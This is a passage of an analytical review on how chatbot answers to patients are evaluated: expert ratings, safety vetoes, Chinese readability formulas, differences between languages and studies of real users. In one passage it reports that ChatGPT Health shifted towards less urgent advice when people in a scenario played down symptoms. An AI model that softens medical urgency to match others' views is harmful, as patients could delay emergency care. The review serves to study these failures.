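High agreement may also concern something other than the answers. Hajjo and colleagues report kappas of 0.84 and 0.94 for their experts, but these measure whether the experts agreed on which cited sources were reliable. It is much easier to recognize a medical journal than to decide whether an explanation of chemotherapy deserves a 5 or a 6. (They also report one source in each set on which all three experts disagreed. That is impossible, because the only marks were "reliable" and "unreliable".)

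Researchers can reduce disagreement by discussing the scale beforehand, as Liu's panel did, or by having raters practise on sample answers. Asking a third expert to decide, as Piao and colleagues did, settles on one grade but doesn't make that grade more certain. If two oncologists disagree about an answer and a third sides with one of them, a patient who asked the outvoted oncologist would still hear a different opinion.

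### Safety as a veto

In an average, a dangerous answer counts only as another low score. In the Turkish study, an answer with major scientific errors gets 1 for accuracy, but if it is clear and short, it can get 5 on each of the other scales, for an overall score of 3.67. Gemini's lowest-rated answer scored 3.50. A seriously wrong answer could therefore have ranked above an acceptable one, although Yilmaz Bozok and colleagues found no clinically important misinformation.

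Ruíz Núñez (2026) argues against this kind of scoring for advice on nutrition during cancer, because a fluent chatbot answer that seems to fit the patient appears clinically adequate even when it is incomplete or unsafe. Bad advice about fasting, restrictive diets or supplements could worsen the condition of someone who is already losing weight and muscle.

Ruíz Núñez separates five qualities: whether the advice is appropriate, whether it is safe, how well it communicates, how transparent it is, and how robust the system is. A high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Experts also raise a *critical safety flag* on any answer with a serious safety problem, which works as a veto regardless of the other scores.

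This is convincing for single answers. Clear writing probably makes dangerous advice more dangerous, because the patient is more likely to understand and follow it, yet averaging the ratings gives the answer a higher score for clarity. Personal details can mislead in the same way. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* (2026), a study of diet plans for a hormonal disorder of the ovaries, models used the patients' laboratory results but still made errors and triggered safety warnings.

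Averaging over many answers makes the problem even harder to see. If a model scores 4.9 on each of 100 answers, replacing one of them with a dangerous answer that scores 1 lowers its average by only about 0.04 points. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) makes a related objection to overall accuracy, which counts every error the same, so two models with equal accuracy may fail in very different ways.

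There is still a practical case for a single total. A hospital that wants to offer patients one chatbot may not be able to choose from five separate scores. A total also uses every rating, so it varies much less by chance than a count of rare failures. To calculate it, researchers must state how much each quality counts, whereas readers of five separate scores may pick the one they like.

A veto also depends on experts who disagree with one another. Suppose four raters each notice a truly dangerous answer 60% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 2% of the time, independently of each other. The result depends on how many of them must raise a flag:

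| Flags needed for a veto | Chance of catching a dangerous answer | Chance of at least one false veto in 20 safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 97% | 80% |
| 2 of 4 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 48% | Under 0.1% |

If one flag is enough to fail an answer, most models whose answers are all safe would still fail a test of 20 questions. If three are necessary, about half of the dangerous answers would pass. Requiring two looks like a reasonable compromise with these invented figures, but real raters may miss the same dangers. Ruíz Núñez's proposed framework still needs validation, and nobody yet knows how consistently experts would raise the flags.

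Software can't easily replace the experts here. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* also reports scores from a program that detects offensive or threatening language, which bad medical advice usually doesn't contain. By that measure, MedAlpaca was the safest of the eight models and Gemma the least safe. The experts, who looked for misleading or distressing content, gave Gemma 2.76 out of 3 for avoiding harm and MedAlpaca only 1.51.

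If the veto lets one dangerous answer disqualify the whole model, rather than only that answer, larger tests will disqualify more models, and developers who want to pass would prefer a smaller, less informative test.

Reporting the share of flagged answers next to the total score avoids most of these problems. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (2026) does this for nine models that gave diet advice to invented patients. It reports a weighted score for how much of the answer key each response covered, and counts a safety flag only if a strict majority of a panel of AI judges agreed. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (2026) instead had three human experts read 144 answers for patients with cirrhosis without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers counted major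 errors and potential harm separately from the score for following guidelines.

A hospital could use such figures to exclude any chatbot with too many flagged answers, then choose the one with the highest total among the rest. It would have to set the limit on flagged answers, which should be lower for questions about stopping chemotherapy than for questions about hair loss.

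## Difficulty of the Chinese text and differences between languages

An answer can pass every safety check and still be too hard for a patient to read. Experts may not notice, because they already know what a hormone receptor is. Researchers therefore also calculate difficulty from the text, as they did in the September 2026 comparison. Research on measuring the difficulty of English text goes back to the 1920s, while the first such research on Chinese appeared in 1971, according to *Measurement method research of Chinese texts’ difficulty based on two-characters continuations*.

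### Why English formulas fail

Most English formulas combine sentence length with word length. One of the best known, the *Flesch-Kincaid grade level*, estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

On the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale, "You need exercise" scores 5.2 and "You need chemotherapy" scores 13.1, because "exercise" has three syllables and "chemotherapy" has five. Counting syllables works tolerably well in English, where technical words tend to be long. In Chinese, the same sentences are 您需要运动 and 您需要化疗. Each character is one syllable, so both sentences have five syllables in three words and would get the same score.

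Chinese also has no spaces between words, as *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* points out. A program has to work out where each word ends before it can count the words, and one designed for English may mistake a whole clause for a single word.

Some researchers use the English formulas anyway. *Decoupled quality and readability in skin cancer education from large language models* and *Performance evaluation of mainstream large language models in cataract science popularization Q&A* both applied seven of them to untranslated Mandarin answers. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say they mainly use the scores to compare models. But that comparison only works if the formulas give harder text worse scores. If the program can't identify individual words, the ranking may depend on little more than punctuation.

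*Performance evaluation of mainstream large language models in autoimmune hepatitis patient education* avoids this problem, but its readability scores depend partly on the wording of the two liver specialists who translated the Chinese answers into English before scoring. If a translator writes "hepatic" instead of "liver", the chatbot's answer scores as harder to read.

### Tools made for Chinese

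One early approach was to count the strokes in each character. *Readability and Content Assessment of Informed Consent Forms* used a 1974 formula that depends mainly on the share of words with fewer than ten strokes. The researchers had no software for it, so they calculated the scores by hand from three 100-word samples of each document. Stroke counts also depend on the script. The word for medicine has nine strokes in simplified Chinese (药) and about twice as many in traditional Chinese (藥), though readers of each script know it equally well.

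Recent chatbot studies mostly use three newer tools.

The Chinese Readability Index Explorer (CRIE) comes from National Taiwan Normal University and gives a text a school grade level from 1 to 12. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI for the Creation of Patient Education* lists CRIE's four core features: the number of difficult words, the share of simple sentences, how common the content words are, and the number of personal pronouns. A word counts as difficult if it isn't on a list of 3,000 common words.

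*AlphaReadabilityChinese* gives separate measures instead of a grade. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* describes nine of them. Higher scores mean harder text on four, including lexical richness (how varied the vocabulary is) and syntactic richness (how varied the sentence structures are). Higher scores mean easier text on the other five, which concern how precise and clear the words' meanings are. A newer version adds a measure of coherence. A model's text can easily score as simple on some of these measures and difficult on others.

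The *Chinese language difficulty coefficient* combines average sentence length with the number of difficult words per 100 words. Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries*, report it together with its two parts for six models, and their figures fit a simple sum:

difficulty coefficient = average sentence length + difficult words per 100 words

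The sum is an inference from their results. It matches all six published coefficients to within 1.6 points, and small gaps are normal because the figures are medians.

### A short answer, scored

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer to a woman who asks about a lump:

| Chinese, divided into words | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 大多数 / **乳房** / **肿块** / 是 / **良性** / 的。 | most / breast / lump / be / benign / (particle) | Most breast lumps are benign. |
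| 但是 / 如果 / **肿块** / 变 / 大， / 请 / 尽快 / 去 / 医院 / 检查。 | but / if / lump / become / big / please / soon / go to / hospital / examine | But if a lump gets bigger, please go to a hospital soon to have it checked. |

The answer has 16 words in two sentences, so the average sentence length is 8 if length is measured in words. If the words in bold aren't on the list of common words, 4 of the 16 are difficult, or 25 per 100. The coefficient is then 8 + 25 = 33.

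Cao and colleagues accept a coefficient of up to 30 for patient information, so even this very plain answer fails. Its coefficient would be about 27 if the list included 乳房 (breast). *Predicting the Linguistic Accessibility of Chinese Health Translations* similarly criticizes English formulas that count hard words for lacking a clear and consistent definition of a hard word.

Punctuation also has a large effect. Chinese writers often join clauses with commas where English writers would start a new sentence. Changing the first full stop to a comma doubles the average sentence length to 16 and raises the coefficient to 41, but a reader would hardly notice the difference.

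### Doubao's long sentences

Cao and colleagues asked each of their six models 36 questions about osteonecrosis of the hip, once in English and once in simplified Chinese. They had the answers by 1 August 2026. They added no instructions to the questions and left the models' web search on. For the Chinese answers, the medians were:

| | Sentence length | Difficult words per 100 | Difficulty coefficient | Chinese Readability Platform score |
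|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.8 | 47.8 | 69.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.3 | 52.1 | 74.9 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3 | 51.6 | 76.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.6 | 51.1 | 82.4 | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 22.9 | 60.4 | 83.9 | 15.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 57.5 | 54.6 | 111.9 | 13.9 |

Doubao's answers rate as by far the hardest on the difficulty coefficient only because their sentences are long. If its sentences were the same length as ChatGPT's, Doubao would score about 77, close to Gemini's score. On the Chinese Readability Platform, another automatic measure, Doubao is practically tied with Qwen for second easiest.

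Cao and colleagues attribute Doubao's difficulty to complex vocabulary and syntax, but in their own AlphaReadabilityChinese results, Doubao had the lowest median of the six for both lexical and syntactic richness. Doubao may instead score as difficult because it writes lists or chains of short clauses with few full stops. A program that ends a sentence only at a full stop would count a whole bulleted list as one sentence. Doubao's English answers also scored as the hardest, at grade 19, so the pattern isn't specific to Chinese.

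Sentence length can hide other causes of difficulty. In *Controlled Sentence Length in Readability Research*, Li, Li and Shao (2025) built a set of Chinese sentences in which the easy and hard ones did not differ in length. Programs that relied on traditional features became much less accurate at telling them apart, while LLMs remained highly accurate. An LLM might therefore measure difficulty better than a formula, but its ratings would need checking against real readers.

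None of the six models met the target of 30, partly because the target is strict. Each model's median was at least 47 difficult words per 100, so a typical answer would have failed even if every sentence had been one word long. To meet the target with 20-word sentences, an answer could have at most one difficult word in ten, which is hard to achieve when explaining bone surgery. China has no unified grade-based standard for health information, as *Evaluating the Performance of Five Leading Large Language Models* notes, so researchers have to choose their own limits. The models came closer to the limit of 12 on the Chinese Readability Platform, but all missed it. Their answers are probably too hard for many patients, though the coefficient exaggerates the problem.

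### Shorter answers for parents

Chatbots can write much more simply when told to. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* asked five models released between April and July 2026 for clear and accessible answers of at most 300 characters. The researchers switched off web search and used each model's strongest reasoning setting.

| | Median CRIE grade | Answers at grades 1–6 | Understandability (of 11) | Actionability (of 3) | Overall quality (of 5) |
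|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.5 | 80% | 9.90 | 1.47 | 4.23 |
| Claude | 6.0 | 77% | 10.00 | 1.87 | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek | 6.0 | 67% | 10.07 | 1.77 | 3.80 |
| Kimi | 6.0 | 87% | 10.10 | 2.07 | 4.00 |
| Qwen | 7.0 | 23% | 9.47 | 2.57 | 3.10 |

CRIE calculated the grades, and experts gave the other scores. ChatGPT had the lowest median grade, while Claude came first for overall quality, Kimi for understandability and Qwen for actionability, which is how clearly a text tells readers what they can do. Qwen was significantly harder to read than each of the other four chatbots, whose CRIE grades didn't differ significantly from one another.

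Qwen is the clearest case of a formula's result matching expert ratings. Its text had the highest reading grade and the most varied vocabulary, and experts gave it the lowest score for understandability. Yet Qwen ranked second when the researchers added understandability and actionability together, because it led in actionability. That lead is doubtful because the actionability score covers only three items, and many of the questions, such as what the Haller index is (a measure of chest deformity depth), don't call for any action.

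ChatGPT-5.6 Sol had the least varied vocabulary of the five models in the pectus excavatum study (lexical richness 3.99) but nearly the most varied of the six in the osteonecrosis study (5.72). The subject and the version of the tool may explain some of this difference, and longer answers naturally contain more different words. Still, the change in rank suggests that the reading difficulty of a model's answers depends heavily on the request. A patient who finds an answer too hard can ask for a shorter, plainer one.

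Kimi-K2.5's ranking for text difficulty depends on the measure used. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, it had the least varied vocabulary of four models in traditional Chinese. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* tested six models on a disease that damages the optic nerves and spinal cord, and what appears to be the same version of Kimi had the highest reading difficulty score, 21.96 compared with 13.54 for DeepSeek. The questions and scripts also differed between the two studies, so the measure may not be the only reason for the different rankings.

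### An early advantage for English

A Chinese patient who reads English could also try asking in English. In January 2024, this would probably have got her a better answer from GPT-4. Liu and colleagues put their 15 patients' questions, and 15 more on specialist matters, to GPT-4 in both languages and to ERNIE Bot 4.0 in Chinese. The median scores were:

| | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, Chinese | ERNIE Bot, Chinese |
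|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions: accuracy (of 6) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patients' questions: practicality (of 4) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist questions: accuracy (of 6) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Specialist questions: practicality (of 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4's English answers scored significantly higher than both sets of Chinese answers in every row, even where the medians are equal. On the specialist questions, 12% of the ratings for the English answers were 4 ("more correct than incorrect") or lower, compared with 37% for the two sets of Chinese answers combined. Liu and colleagues count all of these ratings as hallucinations, but the scale doesn't distinguish invented facts from ordinary mistakes.

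On breast reconstruction, only GPT-4's English answer mentioned the latissimus dorsi flap, in which surgeons rebuild the breast with muscle from the back. In Chinese, GPT-4 got the names of two hormone drugs wrong. It called letrozole 莱特罗唑, which sounds like the correct name, 来曲唑. But it called tamoxifen 泛素酮 instead of 他莫昔芬. 泛素 is the Chinese word for ubiquitin, an unrelated protein, so a patient who searched for 泛素酮 would not find her medicine.

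Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned mainly from English medical texts and may have relied on translation when answering in Chinese. The wrong names fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values (all below 0.001 for accuracy and practicality) suggest, because the 195 ratings of each set of answers came from 13 people rating the same 15 answers and so aren't independent. The raters could also see which language they were reading. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 was significantly more consistent in English than in Chinese, but the counts are 52 and 50 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

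### Smaller differences in newer models

The general advantage for English was much smaller by May 2025, at least on simple questions. Wu and colleagues found that their eleven models answered 95.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly in English and 93.8% in simplified Chinese (p = 0.41). Their regression also gives a language effect of exactly zero, which they treat as strong evidence of equal performance. But in that type of regression, the estimate applies only to the reference model, ChatGLM, which scored 91.9% in both languages.

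Individual models differed more between languages. Grok scored 97.3% in English and 92.6% in Chinese, while DeepSeek scored 93.3% in English and 96.0% in Chinese. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wu and colleagues also rated the explanations, which could reveal faults that right-or-wrong marks would miss, such as a wrong drug name. When the prompt was the question alone, DeepSeek's explanations were rated less understandable in English (7.22 out of 10) than in Chinese (7.92). This was the only language difference in those ratings that remained significant after correction.

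All 150 questions were translated from an English collection, and people in China might ask about other things, such as local drugs or insurance. Asking in another language doesn't help much when a chatbot lacks local knowledge, as with many of GPT-5's mistakes on the Chinese radiation oncology exam.

In the osteonecrosis study, all six models had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 in both languages. Experts found false or unsupported statements in 4 of the 216 answers in each language. The number of answers with minor safety omissions rose from 8 in English to 16 in Chinese. ChatGPT and Claude accounted for the whole increase, each going from one to five, while the other four models together had six in each language. Neither model's increase is statistically significant on its own. The experts judged none of the omissions likely to delay care or lead to unsafe behaviour.

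Language had a clearer effect on the models' readability rankings. ChatGPT was the easiest of the six to read in English, at about grade 12, but the second hardest in Chinese on both the difficulty coefficient and the Chinese Readability Platform. The English and Chinese scores have no common scale, so these results don't establish that its Chinese is harder than its English.

### Unsafe answers in Hong Kong

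The Hong Kong study is closer to breast cancer, although it used traditional Chinese. Its 25 questions came from organizations and online communities for cancer patients, and covered matters such as recurrence, late effects of treatment and emotional support. Four chatbots answered them in both languages in March 2026. Five clinicians then decided together whether each answer was unsafe:

| | Unsafe in English (of 25) | Unsafe in Chinese (of 25) |
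|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| HK Chat-0.6.2 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4 | 2 |

DeepSeek had the best record in English and the worst in Chinese. A hospital that tested only the English versions might have chosen it for patients who would mostly write in Chinese.

But 25 questions are too few to be sure that language made the difference. Even DeepSeek's five-to-nil split has a p-value of 0.06. The researchers tested the differences between models rather than between languages. They report one significant difference, between HK Chat and DeepSeek in English (p = 0.03), but a six-to-nil split gives that value before any correction for the six possible pairs.

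The kinds of mistake also differed by language. In English, chatbots recommended support services from outside Hong Kong, interpreted symptoms of depression too confidently, and gave reassuring interpretations of changing prostate cancer blood test results. One answer conditionally approved of drinking alcohol after treatment for stomach cancer. The unsafe Chinese answers more often gave specific instructions for managing diabetes or high blood pressure during recovery, or recommended supplements of uncertain safety. The panel's strict definition of "unsafe" included any advice to change treatment without a clinician's authorization and any diagnosis without a suitable disclaimer.

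The safety decisions look reliable. An independent researcher who didn't know the panel's decisions applied the same rules to all 250 answers, including 50 from a later test of a better prompt, and agreed with the panel on 248. The panel's five clinicians agreed much less when they separately rated how useful the answers were, with an intraclass correlation of 0.27.

### What the formulas miss

The Hong Kong researchers also correctly point out that the most readable models weren't the most useful, but this could give the impression that simple writing makes answers less useful. In English, DeepSeek was the easiest to read, at grade 8.4, and scored 3.91 out of 5 for usefulness, just behind Gemini's 3.99. Kimi was the hardest to read, at grade 15.8, and the least useful, at 3.61. In Chinese, Kimi had the simplest vocabulary and was again the least useful, but the other three models were almost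 equal in lexical richness. Four models are too few to show a general pattern in either direction.

A trained rater scored the same answers for understandability, using a checklist that covers points such as clear organization and everyday language. The four models' English answers did not differ significantly on this checklist, even though the easiest and hardest were more than seven school grades apart by the readability formula. Gemini scored highest on the checklist, at 87 out of 100. Headings and a sensible order can help a reader through long sentences, but a formula that counts words and syllables does not measure them.

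In *Beyond accuracy*, DeepSeek's answers on care after childbirth scored as harder to read than ChatGPT's on automatic measures, but clinicians found DeepSeek's more readable. The women who had asked the questions reported no significant difference in how understandable the two were.

Medical terms are a particular problem for word lists. A list would count 曲妥珠单抗 (trastuzumab) as difficult, but a patient taking the drug needs to recognize its name on a prescription. An answer that names the drug and explains it is more useful than one that says only "your medicine". A woman several months into treatment probably finds 化疗 (chemotherapy) as familiar as 医院 (hospital), whether or not both words are on the list.

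A readability formula also can't detect dangerous advice. Replacing 请尽快 ("please" and "soon") with 不用 ("no need") in the answer about the lump makes it advise against having a growing lump checked, but raises the difficulty coefficient only from 33 to 34. Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation between calculated readability and either clinical accuracy or safety, in English or in Chinese.

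## What happens when patients and the public use the answers

An expert can judge whether an answer is correct, and a formula can estimate how hard it is to read. But researchers have to test the answer with patients to find out whether they understand it, trust it as much as it deserves and act sensibly on it.

### Breast cancer patients read ChatGPT's summaries

In Split, Croatia, 133 women with breast cancer that had not spread to other organs took part in a double-blind randomized trial between October 2025 and February 2026. Each read two short texts in Croatian, one about exercise during treatment and one about psychological support. Both texts summarized reviews by Cochrane, an organization that collects and assesses evidence on medical treatments. Sixty-seven women read Cochrane's own plain language summaries, and 66 read versions by ChatGPT-4o.

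The women were having chemotherapy or radiotherapy, according to the trial's registration, the University of Split's *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*. The main outcome was how strongly they intended to follow the recommendations, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also rated how much they trusted the text, how clear it was and how confident they were in their decision. Five questions tested their understanding of the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence.

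The results came out in October 2026. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures. But the effect of ChatGPT's version on understanding, intention and confidence depended on the topic. Women who read ChatGPT's text on psychological support were significantly more confident in their decision than those who read Cochrane's.

A small trial can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that two texts work equally well. The researchers therefore added an *equivalence analysis*. This requires a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two texts count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin:

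−margin < difference ± 1.66 × standard error < margin

If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, with 67 women in one group and 66 in the other, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(1/67 + 1/66), or 4.3 points. Even if the two averages were identical, the interval would run from about −7 to +7, so the texts would count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5.

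The analysis supported equivalence for intention, understanding, trust and clarity, but not for confidence. It was exploratory and post hoc, so the results could have influenced the researchers' choice of equivalence margin. The overall figures also combine the two topics, so a gain on one may have cancelled out a loss on the other.

The trial is good evidence for using chatbots to rewrite reliable medical texts for patients, but much weaker evidence about what happens when patients ask a chatbot their own questions. ChatGPT was given the evidence, in the abstracts of Cochrane's reviews, and the women read fixed texts without having to describe their situation or ask anything. The researchers measured the women's intentions, not whether they exercised. The trial also had no group that read nothing, so both summaries could have been equally unhelpful.

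ChatGPT-4o did better in an earlier comparison. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* reports that 13 assessors, 11 of them laypeople, gave its summaries a median readability score two points higher than that of human-written ones. The assessors read a median of six summaries each, so most could probably compare styles, whereas the women in Split saw only one kind. Panels of raters may therefore notice differences that hardly matter to a patient reading only one text, which is a reason not to choose a chatbot based on a small lead in experts' readability scores.

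### The patients' favourite and the doctors'

Patients in a Chinese hospital did prefer one chatbot to the others, but it was the one their doctors liked least. For *Evaluation of Domestic Large Language Models as Educational Tools for Cancer Patients*, 19 oncology nurses helped choose ten common questions about chemotherapy. They include what to do about vomiting, why a treatment cycle lasts 21 days and whether traditional Chinese medicine can treat tumours. Thirteen inpatients and six senior oncologists scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them:

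| | Kimi | DeepSeek | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: easy to understand | 4.62 | 4.37 | 4.29 |
| Patients: effective | 4.48 | 4.22 | 4.09 |
| Doctors: accurate | 3.63 | 4.12 | 4.02 |
| Doctors: comprehensive | 3.77 | 4.10 | 3.78 |
| Doctors: professional | 3.50 | 3.92 | 3.73 |

Patients and doctors didn't necessarily disagree, because they scored different qualities. Kimi's answers may have been both the clearest and the least accurate. The two groups can only disagree about a quality they both rate, as they did about readability in the study on care after childbirth.

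The patients' scores for effectiveness are more worrying, because patients thought the answers that doctors rated least accurate would help them most. A patient can tell whether she understands an explanation of low white blood cell counts, but usually not whether it is right. These results therefore support relying on experts to judge accuracy.

The researchers also averaged all the ratings, which gave DeepSeek 4.19 and Kimi 4.17, practically a tie. This result depends on how many patients and doctors took part, because patients supplied 260 of the 440 ratings for each model. If the two groups had equal weight, DeepSeek would lead by 4.17 to 4.09. If there had been 15 patients instead of 13, with the same average scores within each group, Kimi would have come first.

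All the patients had lung or breast cancer and came from a single hospital. The Kimi version dated from November 2023 and the DeepSeek version from January 2025, which may explain part of the doctors' preference. The ranking is out of date, but similar splits appear elsewhere.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople, mostly young and well educated, rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences and scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. An expert panel that rewards completeness could therefore favour answers that patients find hard to understand.

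*AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology* reports a similar result for GPT-4, which simplified surgical reports for women with gynaecological cancers. Patients found the new versions significantly easier to understand, but experts found them less accurate and less complete on clinical and technical details. A woman who wants to know why she had the operation and how it went can probably do without those details, but she should keep the original report too, because a surgeon giving a second opinion will need them.

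### Models alone and models with users

A person who uses a chatbot also has to decide what to tell it and what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter. They collected the data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which are now old models.

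The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK. Each imagined being the patient in a scenario, for example a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants chatted with one of the models or, in the control group, used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

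The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in chats with users | Chose the best course of action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

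The gap of some 60 percentage points between models and users applies only to naming the condition. Deciding what to do next matters more to a patient, and there the gap was smaller, about 12 points, because the models were right only 56.3% of the time on average. At that accuracy, a user who always followed the model's choice would often have done the wrong thing.

Part of the gap arose because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 the first message contained only some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) helps explain why describing symptoms to a chatbot is hard. Its 15 participants had to judge whether their wording described their symptoms well enough not to mislead the chatbot, and three of them first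 checked or borrowed medical terms from other sources.

An even larger loss came when users left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned at least one in about 69% of chats, but at least half of the users in those chats didn't put one in their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per chat, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

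In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory that conducted the study, says the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. The models also caused part of the problem. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the models told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

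Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these failures. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

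These results are strong evidence against using knowledge scores to predict how well people will use a chatbot. They are less direct evidence against using expert ratings, because no experts rated the chats. Expert panels normally read replies to complete, clearly worded questions. A panel could reasonably give high marks to a reply that lists the right condition next to a wrong one, even though many users would then choose the wrong one.

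People with a real headache may behave differently from participants who were paid £2.25 to imagine having one. They know more about their symptoms than a scenario can describe, but they may also be frightened. The experiment is most relevant to a woman who has just found a lump and is deciding whether to see a doctor. It is less relevant to a patient choosing between two drugs, who already has a diagnosis and an oncologist to ask.

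### Chatbots that ask questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the one finally accepted.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer test to the Oxford experiment, though not a replication of it. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked questions to draw out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

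Those four versions were on average 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the agent using the standard questions that doctors learn (78%) and choosing its own (72%). On the same transcripts, the agent also did better than clinicians, though the clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own. The researchers checked accuracy against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a healthcare provider.

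This is strong evidence that chatbots should interview people about their symptoms, but it doesn't show what people would do with the answer, because Breda and colleagues measured the agent's diagnoses and not the users' decisions. They counted the agent as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five. The participants in Bean's experiment had trouble choosing from about two suggestions, and choosing from five could be harder.

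Tests without real users can also make chatbots look worse than they are. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies that needed immediate hospital care. But the evaluation forced the model to pick a lettered option and didn't let it ask for clarification. Other researchers repeated 17 of the scenarios with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they replaced the exam format with messages like those a patient might write, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points overall, and from 48% to 80% for asthma.

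In the original evaluation, ChatGPT Health's recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when relatives or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. This should still concern families, because a woman who writes "my husband says it's only a cyst" may get less urgent advice about the same lump.

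### Trust and checking among patients in Hunan

Experiments with a single conversation don't show what patients do over months of treatment. Liu, Li and colleagues interviewed 18 women with breast cancer at Hunan Cancer Hospital for *From Searching to Coping* (2026). Half had stage III or IV disease. Fifteen searched on Baidu, seven used DeepSeek and one used Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot. The researchers write that many of the women strongly preferred and trusted AI, but at most eight of the 18 reported using an AI platform. Only women who had searched for health information online could take part, so the interviews can't show how common such searching is.

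Some of the women understood difficult material well. One looked up her cancer's stage although her doctor had told her not to, and correctly concluded from "T1N1M0" on her discharge record that the cancer had not spread to distant organs. Another worked out from her scans, with her daughter's help, that her tumours had shrunk by 68.95% in volume, and took this as proof that her own thinking was right. Doctors usually compare diameters, which can make the same improvement sound much smaller, because a round tumour that loses 69% of its volume becomes only about 32% narrower.

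The women's reasons for trusting DeepSeek had little to do with its accuracy. One woman thought it was objective because it had no vested interests. Another was reassured when her daughter, who helped with the scans, got similar results from DeepSeek and ChatGPT. But agreement between chatbots is weak evidence that they are right, as with the treatment plans in Inner Mongolia. A third woman valued DeepSeek's detailed explanations but said it couldn't replace doctors and nurses. The interviews don't establish whether the chatbots' answers were right, so we can't tell whose trust was justified.

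Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, including 63 who used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked what they read, while 30 followed the advice, so at least 18 followed it without checking it elsewhere. The shares who cross-checked and who followed the advice were both lower than for search engines and health websites. Yun and Bickmore see this as a sign of caution, but checking less is cautious only among people who also ignore the advice.

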